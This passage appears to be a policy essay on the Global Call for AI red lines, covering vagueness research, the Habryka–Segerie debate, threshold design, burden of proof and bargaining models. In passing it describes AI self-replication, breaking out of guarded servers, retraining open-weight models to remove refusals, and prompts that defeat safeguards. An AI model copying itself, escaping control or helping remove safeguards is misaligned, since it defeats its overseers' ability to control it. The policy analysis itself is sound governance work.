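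On average, candidates did not lose support by being vague. Respondents chose the vague candidate half the time, with or without party labels. Tomz and Van Houweling also showed many of them a matching contest, in which a precise candidate stood in the middle of the vague candidate's range. Compared with this precise candidate, the vague candidate did 0.8 percentage points better without party labels and 2.1 points better with them, but gains this small could easily be due to chance.

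The clearest gain came from the candidate's own party. When respondents guessed where a vague candidate really stood, they placed one from their own party about a third of a step closer to themselves than the middle of the range. They did not place vague opponents significantly further away. Being vague won candidates 5.3 points among members of their own party and lost them nothing, on balance, among members of the other. (The numbers behind this are small. Seven of the 14 people who could have switched to their own party's candidate did so, and one of 100 switched away.)

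When candidates had no party labels, people who preferred to avoid risks were about nine points less likely to choose the vague candidate. The estimate was the same for people who felt extremely sure of their own position, though the evidence for that effect was slightly weaker.

If signing a letter works similarly, people who trust whoever is behind it will imagine red lines close to the ones they want. A former minister with no fixed view on self-replicating AI should find it easy to sign. A specialist who has spent years on one limit should be warier, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, did complain that the Global Call avoided the central question of what the lines are.

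The comparison is imperfect because respondents had to pick one of two candidates, whereas people asked to sign a letter can ignore it. The vague candidates also ruled out four of the seven positions on the scale, which is more than the Global Call's signatories rule out.

Vagueness may help real politicians less than imaginary ones. Elizabeth Simas, in *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, ran an experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear health care policy in the 2020 presidential race. The lack of clarity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, hurt her against Elizabeth Warren with some respondents, and made her less popular relative to Donald Trump. Together, the two studies suggest that people will often accept a vague position, but that the vagueness itself is seldom the reason.

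### Whether a specific demand puts people off

Organisers might fear a list because the objections to each item can add up. Suppose that each of the ten examples in the Global Call's FAQ would put off 5% of potential signers. A letter with all ten would lose half of them if a different 5% objected each time, about 40% if the objections were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and only 5% if the same people objected to everything. A letter with one such line would lose 5%. Under these assumptions, Segerie had good reason to leave out a long list, but much less reason to leave out a single line that is easy to accept, such as human control over the launch of nuclear weapons.

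Scientists have another reason to avoid specific proposals, which is the fear of losing credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in a 2017 study, which Tom Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes. They showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist. Each person then read one of six Facebook posts by him. In the mildest, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. In the others he:

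- added information about the risks of climate change;
- discussed the pros and cons of two policies;
- urged people to act, without saying how;
- called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants;
- called for more nuclear power plants.

Only Wilson's post calling for new nuclear plants hurt his credibility, and the harm was slight, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. His call for limits on power plants was just as specific and did no significant harm. Just over half of Americans opposed building nuclear plants in 2014, so readers may have objected to the policy rather than to how specific the post was.

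A follow-up from the same university suggests that even a controversial proposal is often harmless. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, had 2,453 Americans read a short newspaper piece by Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He gave only information, or added a mild proposal, or added a controversial one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was compulsory annual flu shots. Compulsory shots lowered his credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. The controversial proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26, and those on marijuana and climate change made no significant difference. Mild proposals raised it on severe weather and climate change. (A programming mistake left the labels on the scale out of line with its buttons, which makes the exact sizes a bit less reliable.)

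Both teams measured what readers think of a scientist, while Segerie worried about whether prominent people would sign. A former head of state must consider political allies as well as the public. Still, scientists who leave out specific proposals only to protect their credibility are probably too cautious.

Recent American polls on AI fit this picture fairly well. *The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, covers a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. In the survey, 84% said Congress should ensure that somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI, which leaves the remedy open. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems is much more specific, and 86% wanted one. Another 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The margin of error is about four points, so these results are practically the same.

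Support is lower for more drastic proposals. In September 2026, 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards for AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a poll from the same month in which 68% of voters backed a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In another poll, covered in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The polls used different questions and samples, so comparisons between them are rough.

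The AI Policy Institute also found that Democrats supported international coordination more than Republicans did, while the two parties were only two to six points apart on its main safety questions. The word "international" may therefore divide American voters more than a named limit such as an off switch. Researchers could test more cleanly whether leaving the limits open widens support by asking half of a sample about an agreement on unspecified red lines and the other half about an agreement on one named line.

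### Whom an open text wins, and who still refuses

Leaving the limits open does not necessarily attract more signatures. The Global Call has far fewer than the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban. The totals are not a fair measure of popularity, because the organisers were looking for different people. The Global Call's organisers wanted influential names, while only employees of AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*. But the totals do show that a definite demand can attract many signatures. Members of the public risk little by signing a call for a ban, and they may find a ban easier to get excited about than a negotiation.

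Leaving the limits open seems to matter most to people who could lose something by naming specific ones. Amodei runs a company that would have to obey any limit he endorsed, but he can support developing tools without agreeing to stop anything. Organisations have a similar problem, because they need a text that their boards and members can all accept. PauseAI and Z.ai could both sign the Global Call because it left the limits open.

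Geoffrey Hinton did not need the limits left open, since he signed both the Global Call and the Statement on Superintelligence. Segerie may also have been too pessimistic about the word "extinction". Leading AI executives had accepted it in the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, though signing committed them to nothing. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, whose preamble mentions human extinction, a month after the Global Call. Her signature does not prove that most of the other former presidents would have signed too.

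Prominent signatories got the Global Call noticed. Segerie counted 300 media mentions, and Yoshua Bengio presented the call to the UN Security Council within days of its launch. The signatories had asked for an agreement, but Segerie thought that 300 reports of Nobel laureates wanting global AI regulation were "already pretty good", even if the policy never came about. This is a reasonable defence of the letter only as publicity.

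Some people withhold support however open the text is, because they object to international bodies or to the process itself. At the UN in September 2025, the United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI. Segerie pointed out that this did not mean rejecting every international rule, since President Trump had just promised an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons. Mowshowitz described critics of *Pacing the Frontier* who "cry 'international tyranny'" at groundwork for any deal. Others dismissed the statement as profit-seeking. Mowshowitz also noted that, among the major American developers, Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent, although Musk had signed the much more specific pause letter in 2023.

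## What the Global Call rules out and what it leaves open

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the campaigners at PauseAI could both support the Global Call, but not every policy would satisfy it. One way to measure how much it narrows the range of acceptable policies is to imagine possible outcomes at the end of 2026 and check each against the text.

### Five possible outcomes

The outcomes in this table are imaginary.

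| Outcome on 31 December 2026 | Agreed between governments? | Prohibits something definite? | Enforceable? | Grants the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight largest AI developers promise never to release a model that can copy itself without permission | No | Yes | No | No |
| The US Congress bans such models and threatens executives with prison | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 120 governments declare five red lines, without inspections or penalties | Yes | Yes | No | No |
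| Every nuclear power signs a treaty that bans AI from launch decisions, with inspections and sanctions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| 60 governments ban models that score above a stated level on tests of dangerous capabilities, and an international body audits developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company pledge does not meet the Call because the signatories want governments to "build upon and enforce" voluntary commitments, not collect more of them. OpenAI's existing policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, illustrates the problem with relying on pledges. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the policy allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly and remains more protective than the competitor. The organisers define a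 red line as a limit that holds "under any circumstances", and a limit that depends on what competitors do hardly meets that definition.

The national law does not qualify because it is not international, although it might achieve more than a treaty would. American companies build many of the most capable models, so a US ban would apply to them directly, while a treaty among 60 other countries might not. The organisers are also inconsistent, because their FAQ defines red lines as "agreed upon internationally", but the red lines they say "already exist" include companies' own safety policies and the American government's AI Action Plan.

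The declaration fails because it has no enforcement. The organisers would probably still welcome it, since the most they hoped for by the end of the year was a UN resolution or a ministerial statement to open treaty talks.

The nuclear treaty is harder to judge. It meets the request in the letter's last sentence, but the signatories also want "all advanced AI providers" to be accountable to shared thresholds. A treaty on launch procedures would bind defence ministries without limiting what AI companies could build. It also wouldn't address engineered pandemics or disinformation, which the letter names. PauseAI could reasonably complain that nothing had changed, even if a former president reasonably claimed success.

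The threshold treaty easily meets the Global Call's terms, but its effect would depend on where negotiators set the permitted score. A limit just below the score of today's best models would halt frontier development, while one far above anything companies plan to build would require no changes. The Call's signatories could object that the lax version does not prevent "universally unacceptable risks", but they have not agreed on what those are.

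The letter takes a side in one dispute, favoring fixed limits over transparency rules. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers interviews with 25 researchers, five of whom clearly preferred transparency rules. One wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed. Governments could write such rules into a treaty, with inspectors and fines, without granting the Global Call's request, because developers could still build whatever they liked as long as they reported it.

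### Habryka and Segerie

The most detailed argument about the letter's direction took place on LessWrong in the days after the launch. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had posted a summary of a UN Security Council debate. He reported that almost every member favoured regulating AI or setting red lines, and quoted UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who wanted a guarantee that AI "never lowers the barriers" to getting or using prohibited weapons.

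Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, replied that he was glad about the project overall, but that "none of these lines seem very red to me". He wrote that of course everyone would like a clear line, and that the central question was where to draw it. He thought AI had obviously crossed Guterres's line already, because current systems give someone who wants a biological weapon a small but nonzero amount of help. He asked whether Guterres therefore wanted to ban all AI development right now.

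Segerie answered that this was Guterres's line, not the campaign's, and agreed that some red lines are useless or even harmful. He wrote that the exact wording was "pretty finicky" and had to be worked out in a dedicated negotiation. He also defended the letter, saying that no earlier statement with such broad support had said so directly that AI might soon far surpass human abilities, and that this was the source of the danger. He said the next step was to push for concrete lines, and that he had run a workshop on them that day.

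Habryka was not persuaded. He said he read through the campaign's site expecting a red line at any moment and never found one. He rewrote the letter as a call for governments to agree to "govern AI well" by the end of 2026. He thought the organisers' definition didn't help, because a prohibition on AI uses or behaviours is just a law about AI. He also doubted that the lines had to be international, arguing that if the United States passed broad restrictions on AI development, no signatory would complain that these weren't red lines. Lots of people want some AI regulation, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in Habryka's view wants it to override state laws.

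Segerie asked whether they disagreed only because the organisers had put their examples in the FAQ instead of the letter. Habryka said the examples "just sound like generic targets for AI regulation". He used "red line" to mean an identifiable threshold after which governments take drastic action, and he could not find one in the list. People already use AI to conduct mass surveillance and impersonate humans. Models keep getting better at tests of self-replication, with no obvious stopping point.

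He then made up three more red lines, which would ban AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population, systems that communicate inaccurate things or serve as propaganda tools, and systems that take water from communities that are short of it. He thought all three were terrible policies but could not tell them apart from the organisers' examples. Since the organisers would presumably oppose them, he concluded that the organisers wanted a fairly narrow set of policies and were not saying which, which he found "quite sneaky". He ended up less confident that the project was good, and he expected conflict later because people "thought they were signing off on drastically different things".

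Segerie replied that the request was "far from generic" because it was for an international agreement, "not your local Californian regulation", and for hard prohibitions, so governments could not just ask companies to test their models "and call it a day". The letter also listed the risks and demanded enforcement, which an international technical body might carry out. Segerie also offered some more specific limits, such as a ban on deploying any system with "a non-trivial probability of killing everyone", as judged by a panel of experts that an international institution would choose.

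He admitted that limits on AI behaviour have a grey area, but argued that governments should create a threshold if no natural one exists. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft had settled on a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. He did not mind if the figure was ten times higher or lower, as long as there was a threshold. The treaty would not need to contain the threshold, because a technical body could turn the red lines into tests and update them as the science improved. He conceded that Habryka might be right about future conflict and that the negotiations could be painful.

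Segerie is right about the form of the agreement, because a toothless declaration between governments could satisfy Habryka's parody but not the letter. His claim that the letter lists the risks supports his case much less. The list includes "mass unemployment" and "widespread disinformation", so two of Habryka's three joke bans address dangers that the signatories named, and only the one about water does not.

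The signatories also want the lines to be "clear and verifiable", and Habryka's bans are neither. Negotiators could fix that by adding a numerical limit. For example, a ban on AI systems that put more than 5% of a country's workers out of a job within a year would be fairly clear, but I doubt many signatories want it.

### Which dangers count

A treaty on autonomous weapons and a treaty on superintelligence would have little in common. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on superintelligence, would prohibit large training runs and restrict research that contributes to frontier AI. It would mainly affect companies with enormous data centres, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would mainly affect armies, which might break it with quite small models.

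Guterres wanted a binding ban on autonomous weapons by 2026. Habryka was sad about this focus because he thought such weapons had very little to do with catastrophic or existential risk. He feared that concentrating on the weapons would give people a false picture of the dangers and make them less careful elsewhere.

The list of unacceptable risks grows when researchers try to settle it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft about the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After a workshop and written comments, the researchers added slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses. They worried that a narrow focus on future catastrophes would distract from harms that AI already causes. Their final list has eight categories, from weapons of mass destruction to "socioeconomic disruption".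 Few governments would find all eight unacceptable in the same sense, since most already tolerate some job losses from automation.

The letter's only hint about the content of the red lines is that they should build on existing frameworks. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked at what this would mean in practice by searching the laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions where nobody builds frontier AI. They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose models. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Across all 20 jurisdictions, only one prohibition addresses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none addresses offensive cyber capabilities.

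Schwab and colleagues left out defence, national security, the United States and China, so they may have missed some of the most relevant rules. They still conclude that national practice mostly cannot provide a basis for an agreement on red lines. One of them works at The Future Society, which helps run the campaign, so the conclusion is not a hostile one.

Given this finding, negotiators who build on existing law will start with surveillance and children's safety. They will have very little law to build on if they start instead from the letter's warning that AI could "far surpass human capabilities".

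Surveillance is among the ten examples in the organisers' FAQ but not among the six areas that came up at all their workshops. According to Schwab and colleagues, those six areas leave out eight EU bans, including bans on scraping facial images and on identifying people in real time by their faces or other physical traits. These bans are the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the sample.

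### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

Besides use limits and behaviour limits, negotiators could choose capability limits, which prohibit systems that can do something, whether or not they do it. A use limit on biological weapons would forbid people from using AI to make them. A behaviour limit would require the model to refuse to help, however a user asked. A capability limit would forbid companies from releasing a model that could give serious help, even if the model always refused.

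This choice matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can retrain such a model to remove its refusals, so a model that complied with a behaviour limit at release might help with weapons a week later. A capability limit would prevent this, but it could also keep medical researchers from using a model that is good at biology.

The organisers blur the difference between behaviours and capabilities in their FAQ by describing behaviours as "what the AI systems can do". They list their self-replication example under behaviours, but it would prohibit systems "capable of" copying themselves, which is a capability limit.

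Lawmakers have mostly preferred use limits. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern uses and 24 concern capabilities. The other 13 forbid a harmful outcome, whatever the system's design or anyone's intentions. About half of the use limits are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability limits. A serious drawback of use limits is that the authorities can enforce them only after somebody has broken them.

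Officials who agree on the danger can still write very different rules. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to the loss of control over AI:

- Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive humans.
- New South Wales, in Australia, asks about limits on self-replication and switches that can stop a system immediately.
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions.
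- The EU's code of practice obliges developers not to proceed in certain circumstances.

These four all have different thresholds and triggers, so a model could pass one and fail another. A treaty based on any of them could satisfy the Global Call if it had proper enforcement.

Some proposals restrict research, because a ban on large training runs alone would not stop companies from using better algorithms to make models more capable. The draft treaty on superintelligence therefore also restricts some research, though as little as possible. Deciding which research to restrict is hard. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is about how inspectors could check that nobody was doing forbidden work, but it "remains agnostic" about what that work would be. So even people with a definite treaty in mind have put off deciding part of its content. They leave much less undecided than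 the Global Call's signatories do, because they have already said that large training runs would be illegal.

*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) offers another proposal, which is to define red lines by the patterns of reasoning that lead to dangerous outputs, because a list of forbidden outputs is never complete. A rule against explaining how to make illegal drugs, for example, has to cover every drug and every way of asking, and people tend to add new rules only after something dangerous has appeared. A list of reasoning patterns might be shorter, but inspectors would have to find out how a model reasons, which is harder than reading what it writes.

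Negotiators would also have to decide whether a red line is permanent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, but under the same heading it discusses companies' capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards or a pause. A ban on chemical weapons stays in force even if someone finds a safer way to store them, whereas under OpenAI's policy the company would halt development at a critical threshold only until it had specified good enough safeguards. The organisers define red lines as absolute but give OpenAI's rule as an example.

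### Where the threshold lies

None of the 127 prohibitions in the survey by Schwab and colleagues specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reports the views of 166 experts, notes that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

Guterres's phrase "never lowers the barriers" sets the threshold at zero. Raman and colleagues explain that this would give companies a reason not to look for small increases in what a model can do, which evaluators should be able to detect. A small increase should lead to more testing rather than a ban. For weapons of mass destruction, they suggest setting the limit where a model becomes "substantially more useful" for planning and carrying out an attack than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. Researchers can estimate how much more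 useful a model is by giving it to one group of volunteers and only the other sources to another group, then comparing their results.

This mostly answers Habryka's objection to Guterres's line, but somebody still has to decide what counts as substantial and what to compare the model with. Suppose each new model makes volunteers 10% more successful than the previous model did. If the comparison group may use the previous model, no release will look alarming, yet after ten releases the success rate will be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. If the comparison group may use only what was available before the first model, the tenth will look much more dangerous than the first. A treaty worded "substantially more useful" could therefore permit or forbid the same model, depending on what the comparison group may use.

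Power-seeking is harder to define than self-replication. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* tentatively suggests forbidding actions that leave a system substantially more able to achieve its goals in future. Read literally, this rule might stop an AI assistant from installing a useful program. The essay also suggests a list of special cases, which is probably more workable but would need constant additions.

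Habryka denied that even self-replication has a clear line, but his objection and the essay seem to concern different kinds of limit. Copying is a definite event, so a limit on that behaviour can be quite sharp. The ability to copy improves gradually, from following instructions on an open server to breaking out of a guarded one, so a capability limit has to be set somewhere along that range. Raman and colleagues accept self-replication as a possible red line but would place the threshold several levels earlier, to leave a margin of safety. This is sensible, but it gives up the only sharp boundary available, which is the act of copying.

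The limit on self-improvement is already blurred. The organisers' example would prohibit systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. OpenAI also said it had a model that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Since people direct this work, it seems to be permitted. It might still be permitted if the people in charge approved every change without reading it.

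Segerie offered Habryka OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement as an example of a precise line. OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards if a model became a "superhuman research scientist agent". It would do the same if AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the red line is neither precise nor early enough. OpenAI has not defined a generation, a superhuman scientist or "several months". If several months means six, the company could make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate (the critique rounds this up to three) before it had to stop. Anthropic used a doubling of speed instead of a fivefold increase. A fivefold speed-up would also be hard to confirm because measurement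 is poor. One estimate of how quickly training algorithms improve has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The critique proposes a replacement based on tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Developers would halt when this reached two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. The critique acknowledges that the number is somewhat arbitrary but argues for committing to something concrete in advance.

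This is an improvement, because an outsider could tell whether a developer had crossed the line. But it has what *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* calls the specification problem. One interviewee said the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A model might complete two-month software projects without speeding up AI research much, while another might transform research through thousands of short tasks without ever managing a two-month project. A former employee of a leading lab compared red lines to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

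Interviewees also worried about timing. One thought AI might reach any threshold people choose now and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", so a ban would have blocked progress for nothing. OpenAI hesitated to release its GPT-2 model in 2019, and CeSIA's own researchers now think banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. They still want limits in place before the point of no return, which they think people could pass without noticing.

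Segerie's other suggestion, numerical risk limits, would avoid some of these problems by addressing the danger directly. But choosing the number is harder than he made it sound. Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic system failure happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets this limit has about a one in 330,000 chance of such a failure each year. The limit is therefore over 30 times stricter than the one in 10,000 that Segerie gave for both planes and reactors.

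A larger problem is that nobody can measure the probability. Engineers have long records of how aircraft parts fail, but Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and may give only "a very broad plausible range". The experts whom Nate Soares described put the chance that AI destroys civilisation anywhere from 2% to over 90%, and plenty of engineers consider it negligible. A technical body enforcing a limit of one in 10,000 would stop frontier development if it believed the experts and allow it if it believed those engineers. Diplomats who leave the threshold to such a body are therefore asking it to settle the main dispute about AI risk.

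### Who has to prove compliance

The Global Call asks for verifiable red lines and accountable developers, but leaves open who must prove whether a model will cross a line. One treaty could let a developer release a model unless a regulator shows that it will cross the line. Another treaty, with the same line at the same threshold, could allow the release only after the developer shows that the model won't cross it. If neither side can prove its case, the developer may release the model under the first treaty but not under the second.

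Most people who have tried to define red lines favour the second. In their Beijing statement, the IDAIS scientists said developers should have to demonstrate "convincingly" that their systems will not cross the lines. They would accept rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These standards are very different, because companies already run tests, while nobody can prove mathematically how a large language model will behave.

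*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* sets a high standard of proof and gives two reasons why many current developers probably cannot meet it. First, nobody understands how these models work well enough to make confident, quantitative predictions about their behavior. Second, if somebody did, the analysis would probably show that the models cross the lines, because they learn by imitating humans, who do not always behave safely.

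Ordinary testing cannot close this gap. A tester who sends a model 30,000 random requests and sees no violation can be 95% confident that it breaks the rule less than about once in 10,000 requests. A model that answers a billion requests a day could still break the rule up to 100,000 times daily. Real use is also riskier than random testing, since some users search for prompts that defeat the safeguards.

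According to the essay, the standard should depend on what people need to be safe, as it does for nuclear plants, and not on what developers can manage. Developers who cannot meet the standard would have to design a different kind of AI. This position is coherent, but if negotiators adopted even a single behaviour limit, such as a rule that models must never help with biological weapons, and demanded this level of proof, they would in effect ban today's large language models.

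Raman and colleagues want a more flexible approach. Developers would write a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that a model is safe enough, and regulators would need the expertise to check it. This also puts the burden on developers, but a regulator could accept a good argument where proof is impossible. The regulator would largely determine how much this restricted anyone.

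Existing rules are much weaker than either proposal. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing AI or checking claims about it. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow for assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap. More than half of the prohibitions (56%) don't specify who would detect a breach, and most of the others leave the regulated party to monitor itself. The gap is largest in the strictest rules, since 27 of the 39 absolute bans specify no means of detection.

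Independent checking has its own drawbacks. One researcher at a leading lab, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some others thought that enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. The campaign lists mass surveillance among its possible red lines, so enforcement of that kind could conflict with its own aims. Inspecting a few dozen data centres, however, is much less intrusive than watching everyone who writes code. How intrusive the checks would need to be depends on whether the treaty's red lines cover large training runs or research.

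## Whether putting off the choices makes them easier to settle

The Global Call's organisers expect negotiators to decide later which dangers count, where the thresholds lie and who must prove compliance. Deferring these choices probably helped the organisers collect signatures, but a choice that would have divided the signatories in 2025 could divide governments just as badly in 2027.

The case for deferral depends on four premises: the signatories lack the expertise to draft limits, governments are more likely to keep rules they helped write, a badly drawn limit can be worse than none, and somebody will begin the talks.

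### Reasons to wait

Few of the novelists and former presidents who signed could write a treaty definition of self-replication, and Segerie admitted that the campaign's core team struggled with the wording too. But the signatories also included scientists who had already drafted red lines in Beijing, and the people who take over the work of defining the limits may know less than they do. Segerie thought that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, knew little about AI but meant well, and that campaigners should help turn his goodwill into useful policies. They can hardly do that without deciding which policies are useful. Lack of expertise is a good reason to leave exact thresholds to a technical body, but a much weaker reason to leave out what the limit should cover, because the choice between banning autonomous weapons and banning self-replicating AI depends largely on what people fear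 most.

There is better evidence for the idea that governments keep rules they helped to write. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) describes research which found that states generally comply with their agreements and that enforcement explains little of this compliance. He quotes Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who argued that governments would not work so hard to negotiate treaties unless they expected the treaties to constrain them.

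George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave a less flattering explanation of the same record. They argued that states usually comply because they choose how demanding an agreement is, and go only as far as they expect to be able to enforce. AI companies might do the same. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*. A company with that much influence over an actual limit could push for one it already meets.

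A bad limit can do harm. If campaigners name one and companies cross it without consequence, the next limit will be easier to ignore. David Manheim, writing on LessWrong, supports red lines "if, and only if, they have force behind them". He tells a joke about a reservoir whose managers move the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down another five feet whenever the water runs too low.

But a limit in an open letter is only a proposal. If the organisers had published a poor definition of self-replication, critics such as Oliver Habryka could have pointed out the mistakes before any diplomat copied it. A definition written later can still be drafted badly, and its mistakes may end up in a treaty, where they are much harder to fix. Manheim's complaint also applies to unnamed red lines, since nobody can enforce those either.

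The weakest premise is that talks will begin. If no government starts them, the signatories of a procedural demand have no fallback, whereas a company or a single parliament could still adopt a named limit. Governments may also hold talks for show. Fearon writes that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, cared more about using arms control talks to win over public opinion than about reaching agreements. When states think they could not enforce any deal, Fearon expects them to discuss how to make enforcement possible, sign something vague for political reasons, or not bargain at all. A vague declaration on AI could therefore be a first step towards real limits, or a sign that governments don't expect to enforce any.

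Even if all four premises are true, campaigners who have not stated an aim will struggle to agree whether a narrow deal, such as the imaginary nuclear treaty, counts as a success. They would also find it hard to turn down a poor offer, because they have never agreed on the least they would accept.

Naming a limit may also drive supporters away. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the labs whose employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* had championed openness just days earlier. However, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed the letter in favour of open-weight models. Anthropic says it has never wanted to ban them. If pacing AI came to include a limit on releasing model weights, the statement's supporters would probably split.

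Supporters who leave after talks have started have still helped to start them, as people who favor putting off the choices could point out. But those who leave can also campaign against the result, and voters may listen more closely to a former supporter than to someone who opposed the talks from the start.

### Two states and two limits

Suppose two states are negotiating over AI. State 1 has a small army and many AI companies, so it would rather restrict autonomous weapons (limit A). State 2 has a large army and few AI companies, so it would rather restrict big training runs (limit B). The numbers show how much each state gains.

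| Outcome | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit A | 3 | 1 |
| Limit B | 1 | 3 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

These two states are much better placed to agree than the three groups who each preferred no agreement to the others' bans, because both states would gain from either limit. But a letter urging them to reach an agreement does not help them choose a limit, since both already want an agreement. State 1 can sincerely endorse the letter, offer to sign limit A tomorrow and blame State 2 for the delay, and State 2 can do the same with limit B.

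The two states could toss a coin, which would give each 2 on average, or look for a compromise worth 2 to each. But each would have to give up its hope of getting 3.

A letter that named limit A might do more. If both governments came to expect that any deal would be limit A, State 2 would do better to accept 1 than to hold out and get nothing. Limit A would then be a focal point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that focal points can decide this kind of dispute. Somebody else could publish a letter naming limit B, and the states might again have no shared expectation. But a letter that names neither limit gives up the chance to create a focal point.

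### Why a longer future can delay agreement

Axios described the problem facing the AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone will fall behind. This is an enforcement problem, in which everyone knows what cooperation would involve but fears that the others will cheat. Fearon argued that states nearly always have to solve a bargaining problem first, because they can write any treaty in many ways and will disagree about which is best.

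His model has two phases. In the first, two states want different deals, and each holds out until one gives in, which game theorists call a war of attrition. In the second, they carry out the deal, and each can profit by cheating until the other notices. After that, both stop cooperating for good.

Both phases depend on how much the states care about the future. Fearon measures this with a discount rate, *r*, which is roughly the share of its value that a benefit loses if it arrives a year later. States with a low discount rate care a lot about the future.

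The two-state game illustrates this if the payoffs are yearly and a cheat earns 5 a year until the other state notices. The state with the worse deal earns 1 a year for as long as it complies, which is worth 1/*r* in total at a discount rate of *r*. If the other state takes *L* years to notice, cheating is worth 5(1 − e^(−*rL*))/*r*. Complying is at least as good as cheating when *rL* is no more than ln(5/4), or about 0.22. The less the states discount the future, the longer they can take to catch each other without the deal failing.

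In the bargaining phase, a state that holds out loses the 1 a year it could have had by giving in. If the other state gives in first, the state that held out gains an extra 2 a year forever, worth 2/*r*. Suppose neither gives in immediately and each is just willing to keep waiting. Then the yearly rate at which the other state gives in, multiplied by 2/*r*, must equal 1, so that rate is *r*/2. Since either state may give in, the talks end at a rate of *r*, and the average wait is 1/*r* years.

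| Discount rate | Longest time to detect cheating if the deal is to hold | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 10 years |
| 5% | 4.5 years | 20 years |

So states that care more about the future find it easier to enforce a deal but take longer to choose one. On average, waiting leaves each state no better off than if it had accepted the worse limit on the first day.

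These delays are possible but far from certain. The same game has other solutions in which one state gives in at once. Delays are also shorter when the harm from having no agreement is large compared with the difference between the deals. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is 20% better than the worse one and the discount rate is 10%. Even in the slowest case, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time.

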